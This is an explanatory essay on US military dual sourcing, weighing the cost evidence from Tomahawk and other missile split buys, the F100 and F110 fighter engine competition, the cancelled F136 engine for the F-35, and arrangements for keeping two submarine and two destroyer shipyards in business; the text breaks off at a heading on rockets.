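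Congress was nonetheless keen on competition by the early 1980s, after newspapers reported that the military had paid $640 for a toilet cover and $436 for a hammer. The law clearly allowed the armed forces to split an order to keep factories ready for war, but it was unclear whether they could do so just to save money. The Competition in Contracting Act, which became law in July 1984, removed the doubt. From April 1985 an agency could exclude a firm from a purchase in order to establish or maintain another source, if this would increase or maintain competition and probably lower overall costs. A clause in the defence budget for 1984 also withheld money for the full development of any major weapon until the Secretary of Defense either presented a plan for at least two producers or certified that the quantities were too small to justify them.

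The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, thought the evidence was too thin to show whether splitting orders saved money. Its *Cost Effectiveness Of Dual Sourcing For Production Price Competition Is Uncertain* (1984) confirmed that the armed forces had bought 27 of the sampled items from two or more firms in fiscal year 1981, at a total cost of $1.8 billion. The buying offices had not split any of these orders mainly to get a lower price. They could produce a cost-benefit analysis for only one item, and it predicted that the Air Force would probably lose between $600,000 and $4.6 million.

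The newer producers had been making their items for two years less on average, yet they were the cheaper supplier for half of the items, so the first firm's head start did not always last. But GAO pointed out that a government buying some units from the more expensive firm pays more than if it bought everything from the cheaper one, and that difference is the price of keeping the second bidder. The auditors concluded that nobody could yet say whether split buys saved money, and advised the Pentagon to check each case.

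### The Tomahawk missile

The Tomahawk cruise missile is probably the best-documented success. General Dynamics originally built the airframe and McDonnell Douglas the guidance system. The programme office wanted one company to guarantee the whole missile, but General Dynamics would not guarantee McDonnell Douglas's guidance system. The office therefore asked each firm to learn the other's work and build complete missiles. Both agreed, because neither held proprietary rights to the important parts and the office could threaten to bring in a third company.

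The Navy refused to pay for the change. The firms bought their own tooling and gradually recovered the cost through the price of the missiles, which gave them a reason to keep that cost low. Each firm was guaranteed at least 30 per cent of the yearly order, and they bid for the other 40 per cent. To get them to share their technology promptly, the office offered to raise the guaranteed share to 40 per cent for fiscal years 1984 and 1985. Neither firm was ready to compete in 1984, so bidding began a year late.

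| Fiscal year | General Dynamics (missiles) | McDonnell Douglas (missiles) | Average price ($ million, 1985 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 180 | 120 | 1.04 |
| 1986 | 206 | 139 | 0.96 |
| 1987 | 160 | 240 | 0.70 |
| 1988 | 332 | 143 | 0.59 |
| 1989 | 99 | 231 | 0.56 |

Birkler and Large, of the research organisation RAND, thought that serious competition began only in 1987, when McDonnell Douglas underbid General Dynamics by about 15 per cent and won the larger share. General Dynamics then cut its airframe price by 35 per cent and won the larger share back. The average price fell by 46 per cent in four years, whereas it would have fallen by about a fifth on the curve that the programme office assumed for a single producer. Gansler and colleagues also report that reliability rose from 80 to 97 per cent.

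How much the government saved is much less certain. In 1987 the programme office predicted savings of $1.2 billion over a planned 4,591 missiles, and two years later it raised this to between $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion. General Dynamics, working from much the same data, predicted $433 million. Neither was a neutral judge, since the office had its own policy to defend and General Dynamics had lost its position as the only airframe maker. The office said the second source had paid for itself after 130 missiles, while General Dynamics said it took 1,400.

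The estimated savings depend mostly on what a single producer is assumed to have charged. The programme office based that firm's learning curve on the first two batches of missiles, reasoning that the prospect of competition had already affected the price of the next two. This gave a slope of 87.1 per cent. With all four batches, the slope would have been 86.1 per cent and the estimated savings about $500 million lower. Over thousands of missiles, the one-point difference in slope changed the estimate by more than General Dynamics thought the government would save in total.

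Birkler and Large still concluded that the policy had worked, but they listed circumstances that many programmes lack. Bringing in the second firm cost less than 2 per cent of projected production costs. Yearly orders were large enough to support two factories, and the office managed the competition well. General Dynamics had projected a fairly flat learning curve for itself, which made savings easy to demonstrate.

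### Why the studies disagree

Studies of other missiles disagree widely about the savings. Washington compared six studies, whose estimates for the TOW anti-tank missile ranged from 9 to 48 per cent. For the AIM-7F, a version of the Sparrow air-to-air missile, one study found a saving of 14 per cent and another a loss of 25 per cent. A later review, which Dominy and colleagues cite, ranked the AIM-7F as one of the two programmes with the greatest savings.

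Much of the difficulty in estimating savings comes from having to guess what a single producer would have charged. The Sparrow's first producer seems to have kept its price artificially high until the second arrived. An analyst who assumes that price would have continued will find large savings, but they aren't real if ordinary negotiation would have brought the price down anyway. Firms can also lower their prices early to discourage the government from bringing in a rival. Two studies that Anton and Yao reviewed found that the last price before competition was typically below what the learning curve predicted. A Navy official told GAO's staff that talk of a second source might have led the maker of the HARM missile to offer a better price. If the threat of competition is enough to lower the price, a comparison that starts from the reduced price leaves out part of the benefit, and the government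 might get that part without paying for a second factory.

Supporters of split buys argue that competition changes the learning curve itself. A firm without a competitor has little reason to keep learning, they say, so a break-even calculation that assumes steady learning understates the single producer's costs. Gansler and colleagues cite a 1996 finding by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that competition steepened the curves of both producers of tactical missiles by 2 to 9 per cent. A small change would be enough to make splitting the order cheaper. If the two firms in the earlier example learned on an 83 per cent curve while a lone firm stayed on 85 per cent, they would build the 1,000 missiles for about $256 million, slightly less than the lone firm. But a Navy-sponsored study by Michael Beltramo, which Washington describes, found a steeper curve in only one of six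 cases. In the other five, the price dropped when competition began and then fell more slowly than before.

Some analysts think splitting an order can lose money because each factory then produces at a lower rate. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), a Virginia Tech paper, found that dual sourcing lost money on all four missile programmes whose prices it examined. It attributed much of the price difference between contractors to their production rates. A single factory making the whole order would have produced faster and therefore more cheaply, so a study that leaves out production rates overestimates the cost of using one supplier. The size of the correction depends on how strongly each firm's costs respond to its production rate, which outsiders can only estimate.

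Set-up costs matter too, though they tend to be a small share of the cost of a large programme. A Navy study of eight weapons put the cost of bringing in a second source at 2 to 4 per cent of the total. Another study, which applied the same method to 12 Navy programmes, found average savings of 14 per cent after start-up costs of 2.4 per cent, although Washington notes that it omitted some of the costs of competition. Pratt & Whitney's copy of the F404 engine did second worst of the 12. General Electric had little reason to give its rival detailed instructions for building the engine.

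Boger and colleagues offer an explanation based on how busy the aerospace industry was, rather than on accounting. They compared savings estimates for seven programmes, taken from earlier studies, with the industry's level of activity at the time.

| Programme | Years with two producers | Saving or loss (per cent) | Industry capacity in use (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOW missile | 1971–75 | +26 | 64 |
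| Rockeye bomb | 1972–73 | +26 | 71 |
| Bullpup missile | 1961–64 | +19 | 76 |
| Sparrow AIM-7F missile | 1977–80 | −25 | 82 |
| Sidewinder AIM-9D/G missile | 1963–71 | −71 | 82 |
| Shillelagh missile | 1968–69 | −5 | 87 |
| MK-46 torpedo | 1966–69 | −31 | 92 |

All three programmes that saved money did so when the industry was using less than 80 per cent of its capacity. A plausible explanation is that a firm with idle machines may bid on an optimistic estimate of its costs because it needs the work, while a busy firm has less need to win. This fits well with the shipyards that cut their prices for Navy work in the 1980s, when they had almost no commercial orders. But there are only seven cases, and the estimates are disputed. Other studies' estimates for the same Sidewinder range from a 5 per cent loss to a 1 per cent saving.

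The choice of programmes can also bias the results. If the Pentagon brings in a second firm mainly when the first is struggling, programmes with two producers may look expensive because of the first firm's problems. If it does so mainly where the firms would find it hard to collude, the results will look better than they would elsewhere. Thomas Lyon, an economist, tried to correct for this by following many missile programmes over time and modelling which of them acquired a second source.

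Lyon (2000), in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, used data on 14 missile systems with an average of 12.5 years of production each. He expected a second producer to help more with complex missiles, because their makers are less sure of each other's costs and so find it harder to collude. For missiles with complex guidance, a second producer sped up learning but reduced economies of scale somewhat, and on average it lowered unit costs by the seventh year. For simple missiles, it produced no apparent savings. Official policy, however, had encouraged competition particularly for simple technologies.

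Lyon's *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (2006) corrected for the way the Pentagon chose programmes for dual sourcing. The Pentagon more often brought in a second firm after quality problems at the first, and where collusion was likely to be difficult. High costs did not explain the choice. With the correction, dual sourcing reduced costs significantly. This is better evidence than a comparison with one extended learning curve, because it draws on many programmes and allows for the reasons behind the choice. But it comes from missiles, which armed forces buy in large numbers. In the earlier paper, Lyon also left open whether lower production costs would make up for the expense of teaching the second firm and any loss of research effort by the first.

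### Why split buys became rare around 1990

A 2009 review by Mark Arena and John Birkler, summarised by Dominy and colleagues, names three conditions under which splitting an order tends to pay for itself: a fairly flat learning curve, low set-up costs compared with the cost of the first unit, and a large order. (A second frontier AI developer would have high set-up costs, since most of the money goes into building a model before anyone can use it.) Large orders became rare after the Cold War. The US Army had once needed about 600 new tanks a year to maintain its fleet, but it bought 62 in 1997 and then no new ones for years.

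Smaller orders make set-up costs harder to recover. If the order in the first example falls from 1,000 missiles to 500, the buyer still needs a price cut of about 15 per cent to offset the lost learning. But the same $20 million of set-up costs is spread over half as many missiles, so the total cut needed to break even rises from 21 to 26 per cent. In the Tomahawk programme, Pentagon analysts expected a second source to become less attractive if orders fell by a quarter or stayed below 150 missiles a year for several years.

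The Pentagon could retreat from second sourcing without any change in the law, because the 1984 Act permitted second sources but did not require them, and the budget clause exempted programmes with small quantities. Opinion was changing too. At a Pentagon conference on costs in 1989, speakers complained that the government cared too much about price and too little about overall value, and that companies had stopped sharing technical knowledge because they might soon have to compete with each other. Boger and colleagues proposed that the government should instead buy major components separately or sign multi-year contracts.

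Orders in the 1990s were often too small to divide, although the decade should have been a good one for competition if Boger and colleagues were right that contractors cut their prices when they are short of work. Recent advocates of second sourcing put less weight on savings. Letts, McGinn and Beutel, in *Back to the Future*, base their case on the need for several suppliers that can deliver in an emergency.

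## What happened when the US Air Force bought two competing fighter engines?

The US Air Force bought engines of two different designs for its F-15 and F-16 fighters, Pratt & Whitney's F100 and General Electric's F110. The two makers of the Tomahawk, by contrast, built the same missile, so a design fault would have affected both firms' output. The engine makers competed for a share of the order every year from 1984 to 1994. Air Force officials expected to save $2 billion to $3 billion, and the new engines needed about half as many repairs as the old ones. It is hard to say how much of this came from competition, because Pratt & Whitney was already improving its engine. For the F-35, however, the Pentagon cancelled a second engine in 2011, after it had cost more than $2.5 billion.

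### The faults of the F100

The F100 entered service in 1974. According to Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, it produced twice as much thrust for its weight as the best earlier fighter engines, which was what the Air Force had asked for. But in some conditions a disturbance in the airflow stalled the compressor. If the engine did not recover by itself, the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. An F-15 pilot could rely on a second engine during the restart, but the F-16 has only one.

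The F100 also wore out quickly. Its power let pilots fly in new ways, and they moved the throttle up and down far more often than its designers expected. Each cycle heats and cools the engine's parts, which shortens their lives. The design allowed for 1,765 full-throttle movements, but by 1979 the Air Force expected an engine to go through 10,360.

Pratt & Whitney replied that the engine met its specification and said it would fix the faults if the Air Force paid the full cost. Its engineers had warned during development that maintenance would be expensive, and Air Force officials had told them not to worry about that yet. Pratt had a fair case under the contract, but many officers thought the company was arrogant, and the Air Force had no other engine to use. In November 1977 the head of Tactical Air Command complained that all his fighting capability depended on one engine. Strikes at Pratt's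 subcontractors in 1979 put deliveries of both fighters at risk.

### How General Electric got back in

General Electric (GE) had lost the contests to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16. In 1975 it built a demonstration engine to get back into the fighter engine market, spending at least $20 million of its own money. Much of the design came from the B-1 bomber's F101 engine, on which the government had spent about $700 million. GE hoped to sell the new engine to the Navy, but the Navy did not want to spend around $1 billion replacing the engines in its F-14s.

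The Air Force was more interested, and in February 1979 it gave GE a $79.7 million contract to develop the engine far enough for flight tests. It wanted a possible replacement for the F100 and a threat that would make Pratt more cooperative. Pratt lobbied Congress to cut the funding, but by Camm's account this only strengthened the Air Force's support for GE.

Developing the engine, which became the F110, cost about $330 million, whereas the Air Force would have expected to pay $1.5 billion for an entirely new design. GE was also lucky that President Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, after his predecessor had cancelled it, and that the Air Force chose a related GE engine for its tanker aircraft. Sharing parts and tooling with the B-1 and tanker engines lowered the F110's production cost by about a quarter.

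### The 1984 award and the yearly contests

In May 1983 the Air Force asked both firms to bid for 2,004 engines over six years. The following February it split the first year's 160 engines, giving GE 120 for the F-16 and Pratt 40 for the F-15. (It had already ordered another 120 from Pratt without competition, so Pratt still built more than half of that year's engines.)

GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* found that the two offers were comparable if one firm took the whole order, but that GE's was better for a split, mainly because of its warranty. Pratt had priced its own warranty to discourage a split. *Competition in Defense Acquisitions* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Arendt, 2009) reports an initial warranty bid of $53 million for about $130 million worth of engines, while the second source asked for only 5 per cent, or about $6.5 million. Pratt later lowered its warranty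 prices considerably.

GAO pointed out that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either firm. The Air Force accepted this because it expected savings in later competitions, more responsive contractors and more production capacity for war.

GE's early lead did not last. From 1985 to 1990 the two firms' total shares were 51 and 49 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* (2012). For fiscal 1990 Pratt won the larger share for the third year in a row. The Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business* reported that Pratt would build 70 of the 109 standard engines and 68 of the 122 more powerful ones that the Air Force was starting to buy.

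The contracts for the more powerful engines came to $146.4 million for Pratt and $126.8 million for GE, or about $2.15 million and $2.35 million an engine. If both contracts covered the same things, buying GE's 54 engines at Pratt's price would have saved about $10 million. That is roughly 4 per cent of the two contracts' combined value, which seems a modest price for keeping a second bidder.

### Better engines, and two sets of spares

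Pratt competed with an improved F100, the F100-PW-220. Camm compares both new engines with the older F100.

| Measure | Older F100 | GE F110 | Improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls needing a restart, per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Operating cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |
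| Life of the hottest parts (cycles) | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

These figures date from 1986, when the first squadrons were just receiving the engines, so they must be based more on tests and expectations than on long service.

The warranties probably did little to improve the designs. People who worked on the engines told Camm that the firms would have built the same engines without warranties. But the warranties helped the Air Force compare the offers, because a firm that has to pay for failures must reveal in its bid how long it expects its engine to last.

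Two engine types also meant two supply chains, and some Air Force acquisition officers objected to the expense. But a serious fault in one type would affect only part of the fleet. The F110 was well suited to limiting this risk because its main parts came from a bomber engine rather than the F100.

### Would the F100 have improved anyway?

The programme office produced the estimate of $2 billion to $3 billion in net savings. Gansler and colleagues trace it to a 1985 paper, so it was a forecast made before any squadron had the new engines.

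Their 2011 study also gives a much larger estimate of the savings, $9.55 billion on buying the engines and $7.96 billion on running them, reached by adding up yearly figures from 1985 to 1989. The first total can hardly be right, because all 2,004 engines would have cost about $4.5 billion at the average 1990 price of the more powerful engines. The yearly figures are so similar that they may be successive estimates of the same saving.

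GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reports savings in the first four years of nearly 30 per cent on purchases, 16 per cent on operation and support, and 21 per cent overall. These figures compare actual costs with the programme's original estimate, so they include savings that competition did not cause. For example, the revival of the B-1 made GE's engine cheaper to build.

The size of the durability gain also depends on the starting point. Gansler and colleagues say that the interval between major overhauls rose from 900 cycles to 4,000, which is more than fourfold. Camm gives 1,250 cycles for 1979, which makes the gain about threefold. Measured from the 1,800-cycle life in the table, the gain is just over twofold.

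Pratt was improving the F100 before it had a competitor. Modifications more than halved the rate of stalls between early 1976 and the end of 1977, over a year before GE received its contract. The Air Force paid for much of this work. Its fiscal 1981 budget put the cost of one F100 improvement programme at $681 million from 1974 to 1985. That programme produced the longer-lasting core that Pratt used in its new engine.

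On the other hand, the Air Force started a further F100 programme in July 1979, five months after GE's contract, and Pratt completed the specification for its competing engine in June 1983, a month after the request for bids. Most of the technology would probably have arrived anyway, perhaps later, but it seems less likely that Pratt would have cut its warranty prices without a competitor.

### The F-35's second engine

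Both finalists in the contest to build the F-35 chose a Pratt engine, so the engine makers never competed separately. Congress was uneasy about this and in 1996 required the Pentagon to develop an alternative engine. GE and Rolls-Royce produced the F136, which was designed to replace Pratt's F135 in any F-35 without changes to the aircraft.

By the end of fiscal 2009 Congress had provided about $2.5 billion for the F136, and finishing it would cost another $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. The Bush and Obama administrations asked to end the programme in four successive budgets, and Congress refused each time. In 2007 three groups used the same data to work out how much competition would have to save for the second engine to pay for itself. The Congressional Research Service sets out their results, which take into account that the costs come years before the savings.

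| Study | Saving needed (per cent) | Costs that competition would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon cost analysts | 25.6 | Purchase |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 40 | Purchase |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | 18 | Purchase and upkeep |
| GAO | 10.3–12.3 | Purchase and upkeep |

Much of the disagreement comes from the last column. GAO put the extra cost of a second engine at $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion. That is 20 to 26 per cent of the $17.6 billion it expected the Pentagon to spend on buying engines, but only 7 to 9 per cent of the total including decades of spares and maintenance. Allowing for the delay before the savings arrive raises the 7 to 9 per cent to GAO's 10 to 12 per cent. GAO also assumed that competing firms would improve their engines at their own expense, while the other two studies included public money for improvements.

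GAO thought the necessary savings were realistic because of the F-16 engine competition, so its case for the F136 depended on the same uncertain baseline. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, expected savings of 11 to 18 per cent, which would barely be enough even if the firms also competed for maintenance.

By February 2010 Congress had paid for so much of the development that the Pentagon expected two engines to cost about the same as one from then on. It still saw no compelling business case for the second engine. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, said that only the Air Force was likely to buy both. The Navy and Marine Corps had little room aboard ship for two sets of spares, and European partners would probably choose the F136.

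But the threat of competition may already have had an effect. In September 2009 GE and Rolls-Royce offered a fixed price for the F136, and two weeks later Pratt offered to lower the price of the F135.

### The argument about grounding

Supporters of the F136 also worried that one engine fault could ground every F-35. The Institute for Defense Analyses expected the F-35 to make up 95 per cent of American fighters by 2035. In July 2000 the Marine Corps grounded 106 Harrier jets after a faulty engine bearing caused a crash. Engines accounted for about 18 per cent of Navy groundings from 1997 to 2006.

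Pentagon officials replied that engines had become more reliable and that new software would warn pilots before a failure. The F-22 and the Navy's newest F/A-18s already used one engine type each. Every F-35 variant also came from the same aircraft programme, and a second engine would not help if the fault was in the airframe.

That last point is true, but it doesn't justify ignoring engine faults. Gates's objection also matters less for faults than for prices. If the Air Force used one engine and the Navy the other, a fault in either would leave some F-35s flying, even if the two firms seldom bid against each other.

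However, the F136 would not have been fully independent of Pratt, which was to supply the exhaust nozzles and the Marine version's lift fan for every F-35, whichever engine it had. In favour of a second engine, GAO noted that the F135 derives from the F-22's engine, so relying on Pratt alone would leave almost the whole fighter force with similar engine cores. The Congressional Research Service concluded that nobody could calculate the probability of a serious fault appearing late.

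Congress dropped the funding in 2011, and the Pentagon terminated the programme on 25 April. GE and Rolls-Royce continued at their own expense until December.

### The single engine since 2011

In July 2014 the Pentagon briefly grounded every F-35 after an engine fire. The grounding did little harm because the fleet was still small, but it was the kind of event the F136's supporters had warned about.

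All 123 engines that Pratt delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 155 days, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD's Largest Weapons Program* (2025). GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (September 2025) reports that Pratt still earned millions of dollars in incentive fees.

The engine also runs too hot, because the aircraft draws more air from it for cooling than planned. Breaking Defense's *Pratt & Whitney F135 engine undergoes accelerated mission testing* cites a GAO estimate that the resulting wear will add $38 billion to lifetime costs. The F-35 programme office expects an engine core upgrade to avoid most of that cost.

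A competitor might not have prevented all of these problems. Pratt's fees for late engines do look like the result of a weak bargaining position, but the F136 would have had to supply the same cooling air. The Pentagon's cost analysts had warned in 2007 that the F135 was close to its temperature limits and would need more modification than the F136 to produce extra thrust, so the second engine might have coped better. But the F136 had completed only 50 hours of testing by early 2010, against 13,000 for the F135, and might have developed faults of its own.

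Readiness figures are even less useful for judging the engine, because they partly reflect problems, such as unfinished software, that a second engine would not have fixed. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that suppliers lack the capacity to make enough of some key parts. Air Force officials also blamed unfinished software and corrosion, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*.

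### Why the first competition worked

The order for 2,004 engines was large enough to support two production lines, and the Navy and foreign air forces bought the F110 as well. Both firms also made airliner engines, so neither depended entirely on the Air Force's yearly decision. GE could spread the cost of its core parts over civilian sales.

The two engines were also close enough in size for the Air Force to choose between them, although the F110 did not fit the F-15 until GE made a slimmer version by moving some of the engine's external equipment. The Air Force still had this choice when it bought engines for its new F-15EX. It planned to buy them from GE without competition, but Breaking Defense reported that a protest from Pratt in 2020 made it invite bids. GE won a contract that Defense Daily valued at up to nearly $1.6 billion.

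The F-35 met most of these conditions too. The Pentagon planned to buy 2,443 aircraft, GE had a large commercial business, and the engines were designed to be interchangeable. But the F136 cost several billion dollars to develop, while the F110 had cost $330 million because it reused much of an existing engine. The Air Force of the early 1980s was also unhappy enough with Pratt to defend the second engine against the company's lobbying. By 2011, the Pentagon's leaders were satisfied with the F135 and wanted the money for other things.

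## How do governments keep two suppliers in business when there is work for only one?

Pratt & Whitney and General Electric both sold engines to airlines, so either could survive losing the larger share of an Air Force order, but a yard that builds only nuclear submarines has no other customers. If a navy has two such yards and needs one boat a year, it can let one yard close, pay to keep both going, or have them build each boat together. The US Navy chose joint construction for its attack submarines in 1997. It gives each of its two destroyer yards some ships and makes them compete over profit and extra orders. The US Air Force paid for years to keep two families of space rockets ready, although one company owned both. China split each of its five state arms corporations in two in 1999 and later merged three of the pairs again.

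### The minimum sustaining rate

A production line that falls below its minimum sustaining rate loses skilled workers and suppliers. That rate depends on what else the factory makes. O'Rourke (2004), in *Navy Attack Submarine Force-Level Goal and Procurement Rate*, judged that about one attack submarine a year might be enough to sustain the American submarine industry if the Navy also kept buying aircraft carriers. The industry coped with a one-year gap in orders in 2000 but had more trouble with the longer gaps of the 1990s.

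Suppose keeping a second yard open costs a navy $200 million a year. Closing the yard and rebuilding it later would cost $1.5 billion and delay new boats by five years. Keeping it open is cheaper if the navy is certain to need it again within seven and a half years.

Navies seldom know for certain whether they will need a yard again. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the navy will need the yard in ten years' time, and keeping it open until then costs $2 billion. If the navy closes it, the expected cost of rebuilding is $750 million, so keeping it open costs $1.25 billion more on average. That is worth paying only if avoiding the five-year delay would be worth at least $2.5 billion when the need arose. If the chance is 25 per cent, the figure rises to $6.5 billion. The value of avoiding the delay is harder to estimate than the cost of rebuilding, because it depends on what an enemy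 is doing at the time.

The Pentagon faced this choice in January 1993, when it asked RAND to compare shutting down submarine production with continuing at a low rate. *The U.S. Submarine Production Base* (Birkler, Schank and colleagues, 1994) makes that comparison. According to a summary of RAND's work in *Attack Submarine Programs* (Williams, 1995), the cost of finding, rehiring and retraining skilled workers far exceeded every other cost of restarting production.

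### Why the Navy kept Electric Boat open

In 1995 the US Navy had more than 80 attack submarines and planned to cut the force to between 45 and 55. Williams, testifying for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), said the Navy could meet that goal without building another submarine until at least 2003. Two yards could build nuclear-powered ships. Newport News, in Virginia, built aircraft carriers as well as submarines. Electric Boat, in Connecticut, built only submarines, and it risked running out of work before construction of the next class began in 1998.

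The Pentagon therefore wanted to complete a third submarine of the expensive Seawolf class at Electric Boat, mainly, it said, to preserve the industry. The boat would cost about $2.4 billion, of which Congress had already provided $0.9 billion. Williams estimated that cancelling it would save the remaining $1.5 billion, less $500 million for shutting down and restarting production. Keeping the yard busy would thus cost about $1 billion on balance, and the Navy would also get a submarine. The Navy thought that shutting down and restarting could cost as much as $1 billion, which would have reduced the net saving to about $500 million.

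The money mostly supported shipyard workers. Electric Boat's designers had moved on to the next class, and the makers of nuclear components already had orders for the boat's reactor.

Newport News argued that the country needed only one nuclear yard. The Congressional Budget Office's *Submarine Program Issues* (1995) estimated that moving all the work there would save $2.4 billion to $3.7 billion over 30 submarines, or roughly $80 million to $120 million a boat. Most of the lower figure came from spreading the yard's overheads over more ships. The higher figure also depended on Newport News's claim that it would need fewer hours of labour, which CBO could not confirm. The Navy expected to save only about $1.3 billion over 24 boats. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding Programs* (1995) agreed with CBO that a single yard would be much cheaper.

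The Navy replied that a second yard protected it against a disaster at the first, allowed it to build more boats in an emergency, kept competition possible, and preserved Electric Boat's design skills. CBO gave the emergency argument little weight. A submarine took six years to build, so most wars would be over before an extra one was ready, and Newport News said it could build four a year alone. CBO also noted that Newport News had designed the Los Angeles class, which made up most of the attack submarine fleet. Williams suggested that if design was the main concern, the Navy could keep Electric Boat's designers and close its factory.

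### How two yards came to build one submarine

The Navy still planned to build the whole new class at Electric Boat, but Congress wanted competition. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1996 required the Navy to divide the first four boats equally between the yards. According to GAO's *New Attack Submarine* (1996), the Navy estimated that this change would cost about $3 billion over 30 boats, after allowing for savings from competition. GAO could not check the total because the Navy had not provided the supporting figures.

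The Navy was buying too few submarines for the competition that Congress had in mind. It testified in 1996 that it needed to buy at least 1.5 a year, enough to give each of the two yards one boat every two years and have them bid for a third. It did not expect to buy that many for a long time. In 1997 it proposed that the yards build each submarine together, and gave Congress estimates for the fifth boat in what became the Virginia class.

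| Arrangement | Cost of the fifth boat ($ billion, 1995 prices) | Extra cost over one yard ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One yard builds every boat | 1.55 | – |
| Two yards share each boat | 1.65 | 100, give or take 50 |
| Two yards build separate boats | 1.80 | 250 |

Each yard specialises in certain parts of the submarine and makes them for every boat. Both also build reactor compartments, and they take turns at final assembly. Part of the extra $100 million comes from keeping two sets of facilities for those stages and from each yard learning the work more slowly. The yards also have to move sections and staff between Connecticut and Virginia.

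The Navy gave up competition in return. It can still compare the yards' costs and quality on similar work, which gives it some leverage. But the yards have shared many of their trade secrets, and O'Rourke doubted that the Navy could return to competition in a way that was fair to both. When the yards were still rivals, the Navy divided the design of the Seawolf between them so that either could build it. Programme officials said in GAO's *Navy Ships* that the yards were unwilling to open their operations to each other. The arrangement raised costs and caused delays.

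Joint construction has also proved hard to reverse. In 2003, after costs had risen by 24 per cent, the Navy's head of acquisition, John Young, considered having the yards compete for some of the work or moving final assembly to one of them. He ruled out moving everything to one yard because transferring the expertise would cost too much. Nobody knows how much the second yard adds to the price, because no yard has ever built a Virginia-class submarine alone.

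It is also unclear how much protection the Navy has against losing a yard. One argument O'Rourke listed for joint construction was that the country could keep building submarines if a catastrophe closed one yard. But Young told Congress that it was "critical to have both companies providing parts". If so, production would stop until the surviving yard learned the other's work, though learning it would still be quicker than building a new yard.

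In 2018, for example, Hurricane Michael damaged Eastern Shipbuilding's Florida yards while the company was building patrol cutters for the Coast Guard. The Coast Guard later gave a second contract to another builder, Austal.

Design skill needed separate support. By 2005 the Virginia class was in production, and for the first time in the nuclear era the Navy faced several years with no new submarine to design. It asked RAND how to keep its designers because it feared that the next class would otherwise cost more and arrive late.

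The Navy did eventually need more submarines, and it ordered two a year for most of the past decade. *Challenges Facing the Navy's and Coast Guard's Shipbuilding Programs* (Labs, 2026) reports that the yards have completed only 1.1 a year for the past two years and that a boat now takes nine to ten years to build. In the mid-1990s the same yards said they could build seven a year between them. They are now also building larger ballistic missile submarines, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but CBO was too ready to accept that Newport News could build four a year. The yards needed experienced workers and component suppliers as well as docks and cranes. Experienced workers have retired, and about 70 per cent of the suppliers of critical submarine components have no competitor, so the failure of one supplier could hold up both of the shipyards the Navy kept.

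### Destroyers

Bath Iron Works in Maine and Ingalls Shipbuilding in Mississippi have built all the large surface warships the Navy has ordered since fiscal 1985. Unlike the submarine yards, each builds complete ships. Most of these ships have been Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, so a fault in the common design could affect ships from either yard.

At first the Navy had the yards bid for shares of an annual order, much as it did with missile makers. It planned to buy five destroyers a year. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The Navy Dual Source Program for the DDG-51 Aegis Destroyer* (1992) found that each yard needed about two a year to stay in the competition, which left only the fifth ship to compete for. Bath got three ships in 1989 and two in 1990, while Ingalls got two and then three. In 1991 the order fell to four, and each yard got two.

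The yards could predict these awards and bid accordingly. In its 1990 proposal, Ingalls estimated that a third destroyer would add $79 million to its costs and a fourth would add $170 million, although it had room to build at least seven a year. Its officials told the auditors that they had priced the ships to make it attractive for the Navy to give Ingalls the larger share, and that efficiency did not explain the difference.

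The Inspector General estimated that by 1991 the Navy had paid $407 million to keep both yards, about 12 per cent of its spending on the 14 destroyers it had divided between them. He expected it to pay another $1.4 billion by 1999. He recommended that the Navy stop calling this competition and negotiate with each yard based on its actual costs, but the Navy disagreed.

In 1996 the US Navy began to use a method called Profit Related to Offer. Breaking Defense's *Can Navy Afford Next-Gen DDG-51 Destroyer, Packard Award Or Not?* (2012) explains that each yard gets a ship, but the one that offers the lower cost earns a higher profit. In the contracts the article describes, the lower bidder's profit was 14 per cent, and the higher bidder's profit was smaller by 65 per cent of the difference between the two bids.

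Suppose Bath offers to build a destroyer for $600 million and Ingalls for $640 million. Bath's profit is $84 million. Ingalls earns that amount minus 65 per cent of the $40 million difference between the bids, a reduction of $26 million that leaves it with $58 million. If Ingalls had bid about $129 million more than Bath, it would have earned nothing. Bidding too low is also risky for Bath, because the Navy pays only half of any overrun. If its ship cost $640 million, Bath would have to pay $20 million of the extra $40 million.

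The Pentagon estimated that this saved $298 million on three ships, or 12.5 per cent of the money budgeted for the shipbuilders. But it measured the saving against its own budget, and the ships were still under construction, so the estimate is weak evidence that competition lowered the cost.

More recently the yards have also competed over how many ships each will build. NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships, announced six destroyers for Ingalls and four for Bath in *Navy Awards DDG 51 FY18-22 Multiyear Procurement Contracts* (2018). The yards also submitted prices for any extra ships that Congress might fund. When Congress funded a third destroyer in fiscal 2020, Ingalls won the contract, according to USNI News' *Ingalls Shipbuilding Wins Contract for 3rd DDG in FY 2020* (2020). In 2023 the Navy again let only these two yards bid, under a provision for keeping industry ready for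 war, according to contract notices reproduced by HigherGov.

These arrangements have preserved two workforces and some competition, but they have given designers less work. The Navy has revised the Arleigh Burke class several times and bought three ships of another design, but it is still ordering a destroyer it first bought in 1985. According to reports cited by Congressional Research Service (2026), the Navy will suspend work on the destroyer's successor to start a new class of battleship, for which both yards could compete.

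### Two rockets from one company

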